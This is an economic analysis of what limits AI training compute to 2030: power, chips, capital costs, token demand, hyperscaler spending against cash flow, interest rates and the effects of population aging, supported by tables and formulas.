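The study estimated how much power the largest training run in 2030 would need by starting from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, the 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. The researchers expected better chips to cut the power needed by a factor of 4, lower-precision arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer runs by a factor of 3, so the run would need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. They expected US data centers to have 90 gigawatts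 by 2030, with 60 going to other uses. One company might control a third of the remaining 30 and devote 80% of its share to training, which gives 8 gigawatts. Supply slightly exceeded demand, and the study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, was likely to be feasible. Power would be the first constraint, followed by chips.

AI power capacity has since grown faster than the study assumed. The study projected that US capacity would rise 47% a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, a summary of a 2025 paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, assumes that the United States keeps half of the world's AI capacity. Half of the 30 gigawatts in place worldwide at the end of 2025 would be 15, five times the 2023 figure. The starting points are uncertain, though, because the 2025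 paper put US capacity at only 5 gigawatts, and growth in the months between the two estimates can hardly explain the difference. Companies have also planned campuses near the size that the study expected for 2030. Epoch AI lists Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, which would probably draw 2 to 3 gigawatts. Even without construction delays, the record for the largest campus would then be three or four months behind its trend of doubling every seven months.

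The limit set by chip supply has risen as well. The study's median estimate was that chip supply would allow a training run using 100 million H100-equivalents. It assumed one run could use 26% of the world's chips, which implies a total stock of nearly 400 million. The stock is expected to be 57 million at the end of 2026, so it would need to grow only about 60% a year to reach that total by the end of 2030.

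The estimate for data had the widest range, because nobody knew how useful video and images would be for training or whether models could learn from text written by other models. Laboratories have since moved toward reinforcement learning, which relies less on human writing, at least in areas such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the answers. Latency is still a distant limit. The study suggested linking more chips within each group to reduce delays, and Nvidia now sells racks that connect 72 chips instead of the usual eight. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with changes in investor sentiment, regulation and the automation of AI research, but it does not list data or latency.

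### When the ceilings move together

Taking the lowest of several ceilings is right when the inputs are strict complements, as chips and power are for a company that already owns its hardware. But the result depends on how the uncertainties are related. Suppose a forecaster has two ceilings with the same median, and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of σ. If ρ is the correlation between them, the lower ceiling falls short of the median, on average, by

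σ × √((1 − ρ)/π)

on the logarithmic scale. With σ = 1, independent ceilings give a typical result 43% below the median. At a correlation of 0.5 the shortfall is 33%, and at 1 it disappears, since the two ceilings are then always equal. A forecaster who treats related ceilings as independent will therefore forecast too little compute and also give too little weight to very high totals, which require both ceilings to be high.

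Epoch AI's researchers built correlations between inputs into their simulation. They set the correlation between growth in US data center power and growth in chip production at 0.5, reasoning that large investments in chips would bring investments in power. They also let training runs grow longer when chips or power were scarce. The correlations are judgments rather than measurements. They affect only how often high values of the inputs occur together, and do not describe how a shortage of one input changes what companies do about the other.

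One such response is to replace old chips early, so power shortages can increase the demand for chips. If compute per watt has grown 40% a year, a one-gigawatt data center full of three-year-old chips could get 2.7 times the compute from the same electricity by replacing them. An owner who cannot get another gigawatt has a strong reason to do this, whereas one with spare power would keep the old chips running next to the new ones. More efficient chips are then a substitute for electricity, although any given chip and the power it needs are complements. This response has limits, because reaching the baseline with 210 gigawatts, the middle row of the power table, would take efficiency gains of about 74% a year, compared with the recent 40%.

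### Whether money can buy power in time

Epoch AI's newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) disputes that power is the main obstacle. It argues that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so builders can afford to pay far more for a faster supply. The cost figures in the 2024 study allow a rough test of this argument. At $30,000 and 1,700 watts per H100, a gigawatt of chips costs $17.6 billion. The next table adds the cost of a gas power station and of running it at full load for five years, first at the lowest cost and then with carbon capture and 70% spare capacity.

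| Cost of one gigawatt over five years | Cheapest gas ($ billion) | Carbon capture and 70% spare capacity ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| Power station | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| Fuel and operation | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Total | 20.5 | 25.6 |
| Power's share of the total | 14% | 31% |

Including the cost of buildings, networking and staff would lower power's share further. OpenAI's roughly 1.2-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will cost well over $40 billion, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). At that cost, five years of electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the typical price for data centers in 2024, would be about a tenth of the total.

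Waiting a year for power can cost more than the power itself. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, chips lose about 29% of their value in a year, or $5.2 billion for the gigawatt above. Five years of electricity would cost $3.8 billion at the 2024 price. A builder whose chips would otherwise sit idle for a year could pay twice that price for power and still save money.

The 2024 study projected that this advantage would shrink, because chip prices per unit of compute were falling faster than energy efficiency was improving. A dollar's worth of chips would need twice as much power in 2030, raising the cost of power to about 40% of the cost of the chips. If efficiency instead improves at the more recent rate of 40% a year, it nearly keeps pace with falling chip prices, and power stays about as cheap relative to chips as it is now.

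The case for a real bottleneck rests on delivery times. Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has difficulty getting it to them. A developer who offers more for a turbine moves ahead of another buyer, but this doesn't increase the number of turbines. That requires more factories, which manufacturers are reluctant to build because the boom may not last. With a lead time of five years, a turbine ordered in December 2026 arrives after the end of 2030. Until then, spending more can therefore change which projects get turbines much more easily than it can increase the total supply.

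Developers have some faster ways to get power. A solar farm can go up in under two years, and a data center that agrees to use less power when the grid is strained may get a connection earlier. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030, which could help them make those cuts. The central disagreement is over how much extra supply these options can deliver, which no one has yet tested at the scale required.

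Both arguments mostly concern expansions far smaller than the baseline's. Anthropic estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Starting from 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, that means growth of about 50% a year, close to the middle row of the power table. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the 93 large AI sites identified in the *World Energy Outlook* have a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts. Epoch AI's own 2024 study said that expansion beyond about 100 gigawatts would take unprecedented effort. If money overcomes the delays, the middle row looks reachable and perhaps too low, but 600 gigawatts by the end of 2030 would take far more construction than either side describes. Power alone is therefore enough reason to place the forecast below the 2.3 billion baseline.

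### The links between power and chips

The table lists the links a combined forecast would need. A plus sign means more of the first item leads to more of the second, and a minus sign means it leads to less.

| From | To | Sign | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Running compute | + | Months, if chips are waiting | Strong: follows from the identity |
| Compute per watt | Running compute | + | One to three years, as owners replace chips | Strong: site records and hardware data agree |
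| Memory and packaging capacity | Chip output | + | One to two years for memory | Moderate: current shortage, few public figures on output |
| Chip output | Orders for turbines and transformers | + | Months to order, two to five years to deliver | Moderate: turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, but AI was not the only cause |
| Grid queues | On-site gas power | + | Up to five years | Moderate: 70 GW proposed, 5.6 GW under construction |
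| On-site gas power | Turbines left for utilities | − | Up to five years | Moderate: both draw on the same few makers |
| Power shortage | Early replacement of old chips | + | One to two years | Weak: inferred from efficiency gains |
| Export controls | Running compute in China | − | Months to years | Moderate: large gap between the biggest sites, which has other causes too |
| Investment in chips | Investment in power | + | One to five years | Weak: the correlation of 0.5 is an assumption |

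## How the cost of capital and AI progress affect each other

Companies pay for chips and power before earning anything from them, so the growth of compute depends partly on the cost of capital, which is the return that lenders and shareholders demand for funding an investment. A company that borrows pays this return as interest, and one that sells new shares gives up part of its future profits. AI progress affects the cost of capital in turn, because investors offer better terms to companies they expect to grow.

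### From better models to more compute

The loop begins when customers pay for better models. Anthropic took in $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 and $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion for the third.

Investors fund companies based on their revenue and the expectation of more. In November, Anthropic sold 956 million new shares at $83 each in its first public share sale, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or 22 times what it would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Buyers were paying mostly for growth that had not happened. Their expectations can change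 in a day, so funding can rise or fall much faster than revenue.

AI developers then spend the money on compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80% of the total therefore went to models that had not yet earned any revenue.

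More compute brings better models, and Whitfill and colleagues' formula ties the rate of improvement to the growth of compute. AI systems that help with research could raise that rate. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If it does, each dollar of compute will yield more progress, and the loop between capital and AI progress will run faster.

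### Demand for tokens

Investors keep funding new capacity only while they expect customers to use it. AI companies measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people want.

To estimate supply, Epoch AI calculated how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40% of the world's compute, could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. A chip first reads the whole request, at a rate limited by its arithmetic speed. It then writes the answer one token at a time and has to fetch the model from memory for each token, so this stage is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data. After adjusting the calculation to match 111 real test runs, Epoch AI estimated that these chips together could write 20 billion tokens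 a second if each request was 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million if each was 128,000. Coding agents tend to send long requests. Arithmetic capacity is growing 3.4 times a year and memory bandwidth 4.1 times, so arithmetic capacity limits how fast supply can grow in the long run.

To estimate demand, Epoch AI started from the world's roughly 30 million software engineers, about 47% of whom use AI every day. If they all used as many tokens as Meta's employees do, or as many as Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers, they would want between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. Google's token count and the estimated total for all providers have both grown about tenfold a year.

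These ranges leave the date of a shortage very uncertain. At the end of 2025, demand was already eight times supply under the highest demand estimate and the longest requests, while supply was 100 times demand under the lowest estimate and the shortest requests. But the ratio of demand to supply grows by a factor of 2.9 each year, so demand would catch up with supply by early 2030 even in the second case.

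The tenfold growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Total token counts include small models, which need much less compute per token, and falling prices have encouraged people to use more. Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, argues that the shortage is temporary because software development alone caused the squeeze of early 2026 and more than a trillion dollars of new data centers is on the way. The chipmaker TSMC also planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on expanding its capacity, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

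### A shortage in Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's third-quarter results support Epoch AI's view, at least for one company. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blamed a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than its multi-year ones.

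The $5.0 billion, about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter, is the total bill for compute bought at short notice, not the extra cost of buying it that way. Without the donation charge, the company would have made a profit of $1.4 billion, but its adjusted operating margin, which also excludes stock-based pay, is a better guide to the extra cost. That margin fell from 19% to 15% of revenue, largely because of the expensive compute. Four percentage points of $17 billion in revenue is about $0.7 billion, a rough estimate of what scarcity cost Anthropic in three months.

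Anthropic has responded by reserving capacity years ahead. Its commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, now total about $895 billion over the next two decades. This protects it from high short-term prices but exposes it to a fall in demand. At the end of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future spending, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Spread evenly, Anthropic's commitments come to $45 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could absorb a bad year or two.

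The same shortage benefits the companies that own the chips. Third-quarter cloud revenue rose 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google from a year earlier. But their order books depend on their customers' prospects. Anthropic alone had promised at least $390 billion to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceXAI.

### When spending overtook cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Exponential trends fitted to data from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026 had spending growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%. If both trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026.

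The five companies' spending passed their cash flow on schedule or slightly early. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion in cash, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). Their spending had never exceeded their cash flow in data going back to 2011, and a year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter, within the range Epoch AI gave for different choices of data.

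Epoch AI's dates for single companies were less accurate. It expected spending to overtake cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year, but both spent more than their cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, by $9.1 billion and $2.1 billion, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). A European Union fine of $5.2 billion explains only part of Alphabet's shortfall. Microsoft, which Epoch AI expected to cross last, still had $18.6 billion left over. Late delivery of data centers helped postpone a shortfall there, because Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion when outside suppliers fell behind, as *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports.

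All five companies remain profitable. A company pays for a data center upfront but deducts the cost from its profits over the years it expects to use it, so it can report rising profits while running out of cash. To save cash, the five cut their share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion, a saving they cannot repeat. Alphabet raised $41 billion in the third quarter by selling shares and borrowing, and in October Microsoft sold dollar bonds for the first time since 2017. The rating agency S&P expects the large cloud companies to overspend in both 2026 and 2027 and their cash flow to recover only by 2029.

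Epoch AI fitted its trend to years when the five companies could pay for their growth from their own businesses. That data therefore cannot show forecasters how fast the companies will buy compute when they have to persuade bond buyers, new shareholders or Gulf investment funds to pay for part of it.

### What the baseline would cost

The baseline of 2.3 billion H100-equivalents assumes that new compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years, spending has to grow about 77% a year. The table applies that rate and two slower ones to the five companies, starting from their annualized spending and cash flow for the first nine months of 2026. Every row assumes that cash flow grows 23% a year and that the five companies' share of the world's purchases stays constant.

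| Growth in spending | Growth in new compute | World total, end of 2030 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Five companies' spending in 2030 ($ trillion) | Outside money needed in 2030 ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% a year | 1.7× | 740 | 1.7 | Almost none |
| 40% a year | 2.0× | 1,100 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 77% a year | 2.5× | 2,300 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

In the last row, five companies spend the equivalent of more than a fifth of current annual US GDP, and three-quarters of the money comes from outside the companies. Even the first row leaves nothing for shareholders.

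The 23% growth in cash flow is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If the loop works, more compute brings in more revenue and cash flow grows faster, an effect Epoch AI leaves out of its projection. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If the five companies' cash flow grew at that rate, it would nearly cover the spending in the middle row. To cover the baseline's spending, cash flow would have to grow more than three times as fast as it has since 2023.

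Forecasts for 2027 do not show which row is closest. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027 (growth of about 37%), while 王 gives an industry estimate of $1.3 trillion (78%). Forecasts of this spending have recently been too low. Wall Street's average forecast for 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). But even if spending grew 78% in 2027, three years of ever larger borrowing would remain before the end of 2030.

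### One gigawatt at 8% and at 12%

When the cost of capital rises, a given budget also buys less compute. The cost of OpenAI's Abilene campus suggests a price of about $35 billion per gigawatt. Google spends about 65% of its technical investment on servers and networking and 35% on data centers. With the same split, a gigawatt would take $22.75 billion of equipment, which its owner writes off over five years, and $12.25 billion of buildings and electrical systems, which might last twenty.

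The yearly payment that recovers an investment of K over n years, at a cost of capital r, is

yearly cost = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

| Yearly cost of one gigawatt | At 8% ($ billion) | At 12% ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, over 5 years | 5.7 | 6.3 | +11% |
| Buildings and electrical systems, over 20 years | 1.2 | 1.6 | +31% |
| Electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |
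| Total | 7.7 | 8.7 | +13% |

Raising the cost of capital from 8% to 12% adds $1.0 billion a year, or 13%, to the total cost. Doubling the price of electricity adds $0.8 billion, or 10%. The total rises by much less than the 50% increase in the cost of capital because chips lose their value so quickly that most of each payment repays their purchase price.

A higher cost of capital raises the annual cost of long-lived assets more than that of short-lived ones. A power station with a twenty-year life costs 31% more a year at a 12% cost of capital than at 8%, so a rise in interest rates discourages new power supply more than new chips. Higher rates also interact with slow grid connections by making delays more expensive. If a finished $35 billion site waits a year for its connection, the money tied up in it costs $2.8 billion at 8% and $4.2 billion at 12%, in addition to the value that the chips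 lose.

With a fixed budget, a 13% rise in cost means about 12% less compute, while the rows of the funding table differ by a factor of three. For 2030, the amount investors are willing to provide matters much more than the interest rate they charge, at least within this range.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became less willing to fund AI between late October and early December 2026. On October 29, Alphabet's shares fell more than 12%, their largest one-day fall ever, after it reported spending more cash than it brought in. After a 12.6% fall in its share price, a company must sell 14% more shares to raise the same amount.

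On November 5, two days after midterm voters backed limits on data centers, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Investors also worried about financing, construction delays and the returns on AI spending (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose to a record. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. High borrowing costs had been unsettling AI shares for months (Seattle DJC, *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks*, 2026).

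A third fall, on December 4, followed the loop in reverse. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, had a muted reception. The company's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in Oracle, which builds data centers for OpenAI, fell to their lowest in more than three years. Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% for a different reason, a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

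The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell that day from 5.08% to 5.02%, so investors wanted a higher return for the risks of AI, not for lending in general. They still invested in some AI companies. Anthropic sold its shares above its proposed price range less than two weeks after the November fall.

### How a squeeze would reach compute

Much of the spending for the next few years is already under contract, so a funding squeeze would reduce new orders first. A laboratory short of money would probably cut research before it cut the compute that serves paying customers. That would protect this year's revenue but weaken the next model, which would make it harder to raise money. The world's total compute would fall by less than the laboratory's, because another company could rent the chips it gave up.

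The effect of a slowdown on the 2030 baseline depends on whether construction recovers afterwards. If the UBS figure proves right, the United States, which has about half of the world's AI capacity, would add 30% less compute in 2028, and the world would add 15% less. If construction returned to its old path in 2029, the baseline for 2030 would fall by only about 1%. If it continued from the lower level at the same growth rate, the baseline would fall by about 14%. The second case is more likely if suppliers respond to a bad year by cancelling new factories, and turbine makers were already reluctant to expand.

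### Expected growth and interest rates

Expected AI progress could also raise interest rates for everyone. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so lenders have to offer higher rates to attract savings. A standard formula expresses the idea:

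r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the real rate is 3% if people expect growth of 2% a year and 7% if they expect 6%. Fear of a catastrophe also raises the rate, because it gives people less reason to save. If they see a 2% chance each year that AI will kill everyone, the rate rises by about two percentage points.

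The rise from 3% to 7% is four percentage points, and a rise of that size added 13% to the yearly cost in the gigawatt example. Growth that fast would presumably raise the demand for AI by far more than 13%, so higher rates would slow the loop without stopping it.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also use the formula in reverse, inferring from low long-term rates that markets do not expect transformative AI soon. The 5.02% bond yield of December 2026 supports the same inference. Part of that yield compensates lenders for inflation, but even if all of it were real, the same values of ρ and θ would imply expected growth of about 4% a year over the next decade. That is fast for a rich country but far slower than growth would be in a scenario like AI 2027.

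This inference has several weaknesses. Economists disagree about θ, and real interest rates have followed growth only loosely. Uncertainty lowers rates, because people save more when they cannot predict their income. In the usual extension of the formula, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in annual consumption growth lowers the rate by two points when θ is 2. If the profits go to a few owners while many workers fear for their wages, those workers may also save more, and rates could fall even as the economy grows faster. Finally, investors who think rates are too low can profit only by betting against bonds, perhaps for years, and few can afford to wait that long.

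Borrowing by the AI companies can raise rates even if nobody expects such rapid growth. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that AI-related investment supplied about one percentage point of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, nearly 40% of the total. If five companies needed $5.6 trillion of outside funding in 2030, they would compete for it with governments, home buyers and other businesses, and would probably have to pay more than today's rates. How far rates would rise depends on how much people save, which population aging affects.

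## How population aging affects AI and is affected by it

As families have fewer children and people live longer, populations age, which changes how many workers can build and use AI, how much households save, and how much governments have to borrow. AI may in turn make up for some of the output lost as the workforce shrinks. Demographers can predict age structure far better than the other trends behind AI can be predicted, but the effects of aging on AI are much less certain.

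### Scarce workers and robots

When workers of one kind become scarce, their wages rise and firms save more by replacing them with machines. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) tested whether this happened with industrial robots. In their model, workers up to age 55 do manual production work and older workers do support work. Firms automate a production task when a worker costs more than a machine that does the same job, so they automate more when there are fewer younger workers for each older one.

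One study of 60 countries compared the expected change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55 with the growth in robots per thousand industrial workers from 1993 to 2014. Aging alone explains about 35% of the differences in robot growth between countries. With controls for region, income, population, schooling and initial age structure, a country whose ratio was expected to rise by 10 percentage points more added about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. Germany's expected rise was 23 points larger than that of the United States, which accounts for about half of the gap in robot adoption between them.

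Robots could also affect aging, for example if automated countries attract fewer young migrants. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted each country's aging from its past birth rates, which later robot adoption could not have affected, and their estimate of aging's effect on adoption rose by 8%. Adding more controls lowered the estimate by up to 27%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Current and expected aging predicted adoption but past aging did not, which is consistent with firms buying machines for the workforce they expect to have.

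These results apply only partly to current AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found the same pattern for other automatic machinery, such as welding machines, but not for computers, the technology in their data closest to AI. Their explanation is that computers help workers instead of replacing them. AI agents that complete tasks lasting several hours on their own are closer to robots, because they can replace workers. But most of those tasks are office work, which their model assigns to older workers, who become more plentiful as a country ages. Aging should therefore raise demand for AI that controls robots more than for AI that writes software. Slower population growth did not explain the results, so they don't support the claim that any labor shortage speeds up automation.

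*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) extends this line of work to AI, with a model of the US economy that treats AI as a separate kind of capital. The paper notes that most people had adopted generative AI within three years of its release, faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. Age structure barely changes in three years, so aging cannot explain that speed. Aging might still help explain which countries end up using AI most.

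### The people who build fabs and power lines

Aging also reduces the number of people who can build what AI needs. Heavy manufacturing, construction and utilities, whose companies build data centers and extend the grid, rely more on workers under 56 than other industries do, according to the US census data that Acemoglu and Restrepo used. There is more scope for robots in electronics than in construction or utilities, so a chip factory can replace retiring staff with machines more easily than a grid company can replace its line workers.

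South Korea, which makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, is aging faster than any other country in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sample. In 2014 it had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers, compared with 8.4 in the United States. South Korean women have had fewer than one child on average since 2018, and Taiwan's birth rate fell to a similar level around 2020. These low birth rates will start to reduce the two workforces around 2040. Until then, the workforces will shrink mainly because the large generations born in the 1960s are retiring.

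A rough calculation with made-up numbers shows how much retirement could matter in a trade such as electrical work. If careers last 40 years and every age is equally common, 2.5% of electricians retire each year. If instead a third of them are within ten years of retirement, 3.3% retire each year, and over four years the trade loses an extra 3.3% of its members. Suppose also that 5% of electricians work on AI sites and that their number has to grow 47% a year, like power capacity in the middle row of the power table. After four years, AI sites would need 23% of today's electricians. That increase of 18% of today's electricians is more than five times the extra loss from aging.

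If these numbers are roughly right, a shortage of electricians before 2030 would come mostly from the speed of the expansion. An apprenticeship in the United States usually takes four to five years, so someone who starts in December 2026 will qualify around the end of 2030 or later. Until then, AI developers can get more electricians mainly by paying them to leave other work, such as building homes.

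### More saving or more debt

Economists disagree about how aging affects saving and interest rates. *The Race Between Asset Supply and Asset Demand* (Auclert, Malmberg and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that people build up assets while working and still hold much of them in old age, so an older population wants to own more assets. But an older population also raises government spending on pensions and health care, and if the government borrows to pay for it, there are more bonds for people to own.

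Interest rates settle where people want to hold exactly the assets that exist. A higher rate encourages saving and makes existing assets worth less, so it closes a gap from both sides. On the logarithmic scale:

change in interest rate = (growth in asset supply − growth in asset demand) / (ε_s + ε_d)

Both growth terms are measured at an unchanged interest rate. For each percentage point the rate rises, asset supply falls by ε_s percent and asset demand rises by ε_d percent. Auclert and colleagues put ε_s at 20 and ε_d at 10 for the period to 2100. They expect US asset demand, which was 637% of GDP in 2024, to grow by about 300% of GDP by then, mostly because of aging. That is a logarithmic increase of 39%, and dividing it by 30, the sum of ε_s and ε_d, gives a fall in the interest rate of 1.3 percentage points. Their more exact figure is about 1.2.

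If taxes and benefits stay as they are, however, growing government debt would push interest rates up. The cost of Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid would rise from 11% of GDP to nearly 20% by 2100, and the supply of assets would grow by nearly 500% of GDP. The United States could hold its debt at about 250% of GDP without higher rates, but only with tax increases or spending cuts worth about 12% of GDP.

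The economists Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan expect higher interest rates and inflation. According to VoxEU's summary of their 2020 book, aging lowers saving and makes workers scarce, which raises wages and then prices. Their 2026 sequel puts more weight on public finances. LSE's *The unanchored central banker* (2026) summarizes their argument that government borrowing easily outweighs any additional saving by households. Pradhan also cites lasting demand for new housing, according to Hidden Forces' *How demographics will break the bond market*.

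Part of the disagreement comes from measuring saving in some cases and wealth in others. A retired woman who sells shares each year has negative saving, but she may still own far more than a man of 35 who saves every month. As a population ages, the saving rate can therefore fall while total wealth rises. Auclert and colleagues argue that wealth is the better guide to long-run interest rates, and their estimates of the past support this. They calculate that aging lowered US rates by about 1.6 percentage points between 1950 and 2024, while the average return on assets fell by about 2 points.

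Both camps expect interest rates to rise if governments keep borrowing to pay for aging, but they disagree about when. Auclert and colleagues expect additional government debt worth 100% of GDP by about 2060. In their equation, that would raise rates by half a percentage point, though growing demand for assets would offset some of the increase. Goodhart expects higher rates much sooner. In the Financial Times interview *Demography is going to make life worse and worse and worse*, he says that deficits make higher rates likely and that spending on data centers and energy makes AI inflationary for now.

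Either outcome would change AI companies' costs modestly. Each extra percentage point on the cost of capital adds about 3% to the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt data center in the earlier example. The five large companies' outside funding would matter more. Under the baseline, it reaches $5.6 trillion in 2030, more than 15% of US GDP. In the equation, one year of that much funding would raise interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points. The immediate effect would probably be larger, because savers need years to adjust.

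AI could also raise interest rates by raising growth. Rachel (2025) estimates in *What Next for r\*?* that the natural rate of interest, the real rate that balances saving and investment once temporary shocks have passed, is between 0% and 1.2% in advanced economies. He expects it to decline gently if nothing new happens, but an AI boom would add about one percentage point over several years. Over the next decade, AI will therefore probably move interest rates more than aging does.

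Aging and debt also interact in the strict sense. Auclert and colleagues use an ε_d of 7.6 for the past and 10 for the future, because people who expect longer lives respond more to the return on their savings. With the higher value, the same percentage increase in debt raises interest rates about 8% less. Rachel also warns against assuming that these responses stay fixed.

### Whether AI can pay for aging

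If AI makes workers more productive, a smaller share of the population could support the rest. Auclert and colleagues expect the three US programs to cost 14% of GDP in 2050, up from 11%. To keep the cost at 11% of GDP with the same projected spending, GDP would have to be 27% larger than projected, which takes about 0.9 percentage points of extra growth every year from 2024.

That assumes benefits don't rise with the additional output. Auclert and colleagues instead assume that benefits at each age grow as fast as productivity. Faster growth would then raise spending and GDP together, leaving spending almost unchanged as a share of GDP. US law falls between these cases because it ties a new retiree's pension to average wages but afterwards raises it only with prices.

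How much AI helps also depends on who earns the extra income. Payroll taxes on wages pay for much of Social Security and Medicare. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the industries easiest to automate, aging raised productivity but reduced the share of income going to workers. If AI has the same effect across the economy, payroll taxes will collect less of the gain. Auclert and colleagues still conclude that faster growth helps the government on balance, despite higher interest rates. Raising the minimum age for both Social Security and Medicare to 75 would not be enough alone, since the gap in 2100 would still be about 8% of GDP.

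AI could also affect aging through medicine. Goodhart thinks public finances depend less on AI than on whether doctors learn to deal with dementia. If AI speeds up dementia research, it could cut the cost of care, but if it only lengthens retirement, it could raise spending.

### Vanguard's joint model

Vanguard, one of the world's largest asset managers, has estimated many of these links together. Davis, Khang and colleagues (2024), in *AI, demographics and the US economy*, describe a model of the slow forces they call megatrends, chiefly technology, demographics, government deficits and globalization. They assembled quarterly US data from 1890 to 2023 on 15 variables and estimated this equation:

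y(t) = B₁y(t−1) + … + B₅y(t−5) + Cx(t) + u(t)

The vector y contains 11 variables that affect one another, such as productivity growth, the deficit, inflation and interest rates. Each depends on the values of all 11 over the previous five quarters. The vector x contains population growth, age structure, geopolitical risk and temperature, which affect the variables in y but are not affected by them. B and C are the estimated strengths of these effects, and u is what the model doesn't explain. To separate causes, Davis and colleagues assumed that slow trends can affect financial markets within the same quarter, but that financial markets generally can't affect slow trends that quickly.

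The megatrends account for about 60% of the variation in growth per person since 1890. Demographics account for only 2% of the variation in inflation, which is evidence against Goodhart and Pradhan's claim that a shortage of workers directly raises prices. It is weaker evidence against their 2026 argument, because the model includes borrowing for pensions and health care under deficits, which account for 14%. The evidence is also limited because the United States has never had a population as old as the one it will have in 2040.

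Davis and colleagues then simulated the years to 2040. The last column of the table compounds their growth rates over twelve years.

| Scenario | Probability | US growth a year, 2028–2040 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises productivity strongly | 45–55% | 3.1% | 44% |
| AI disappoints and deficits dominate | 30–40% | 1.0% | 13% |
| Growth stays near its recent pace | 10–20% | 2.0% | 27% |

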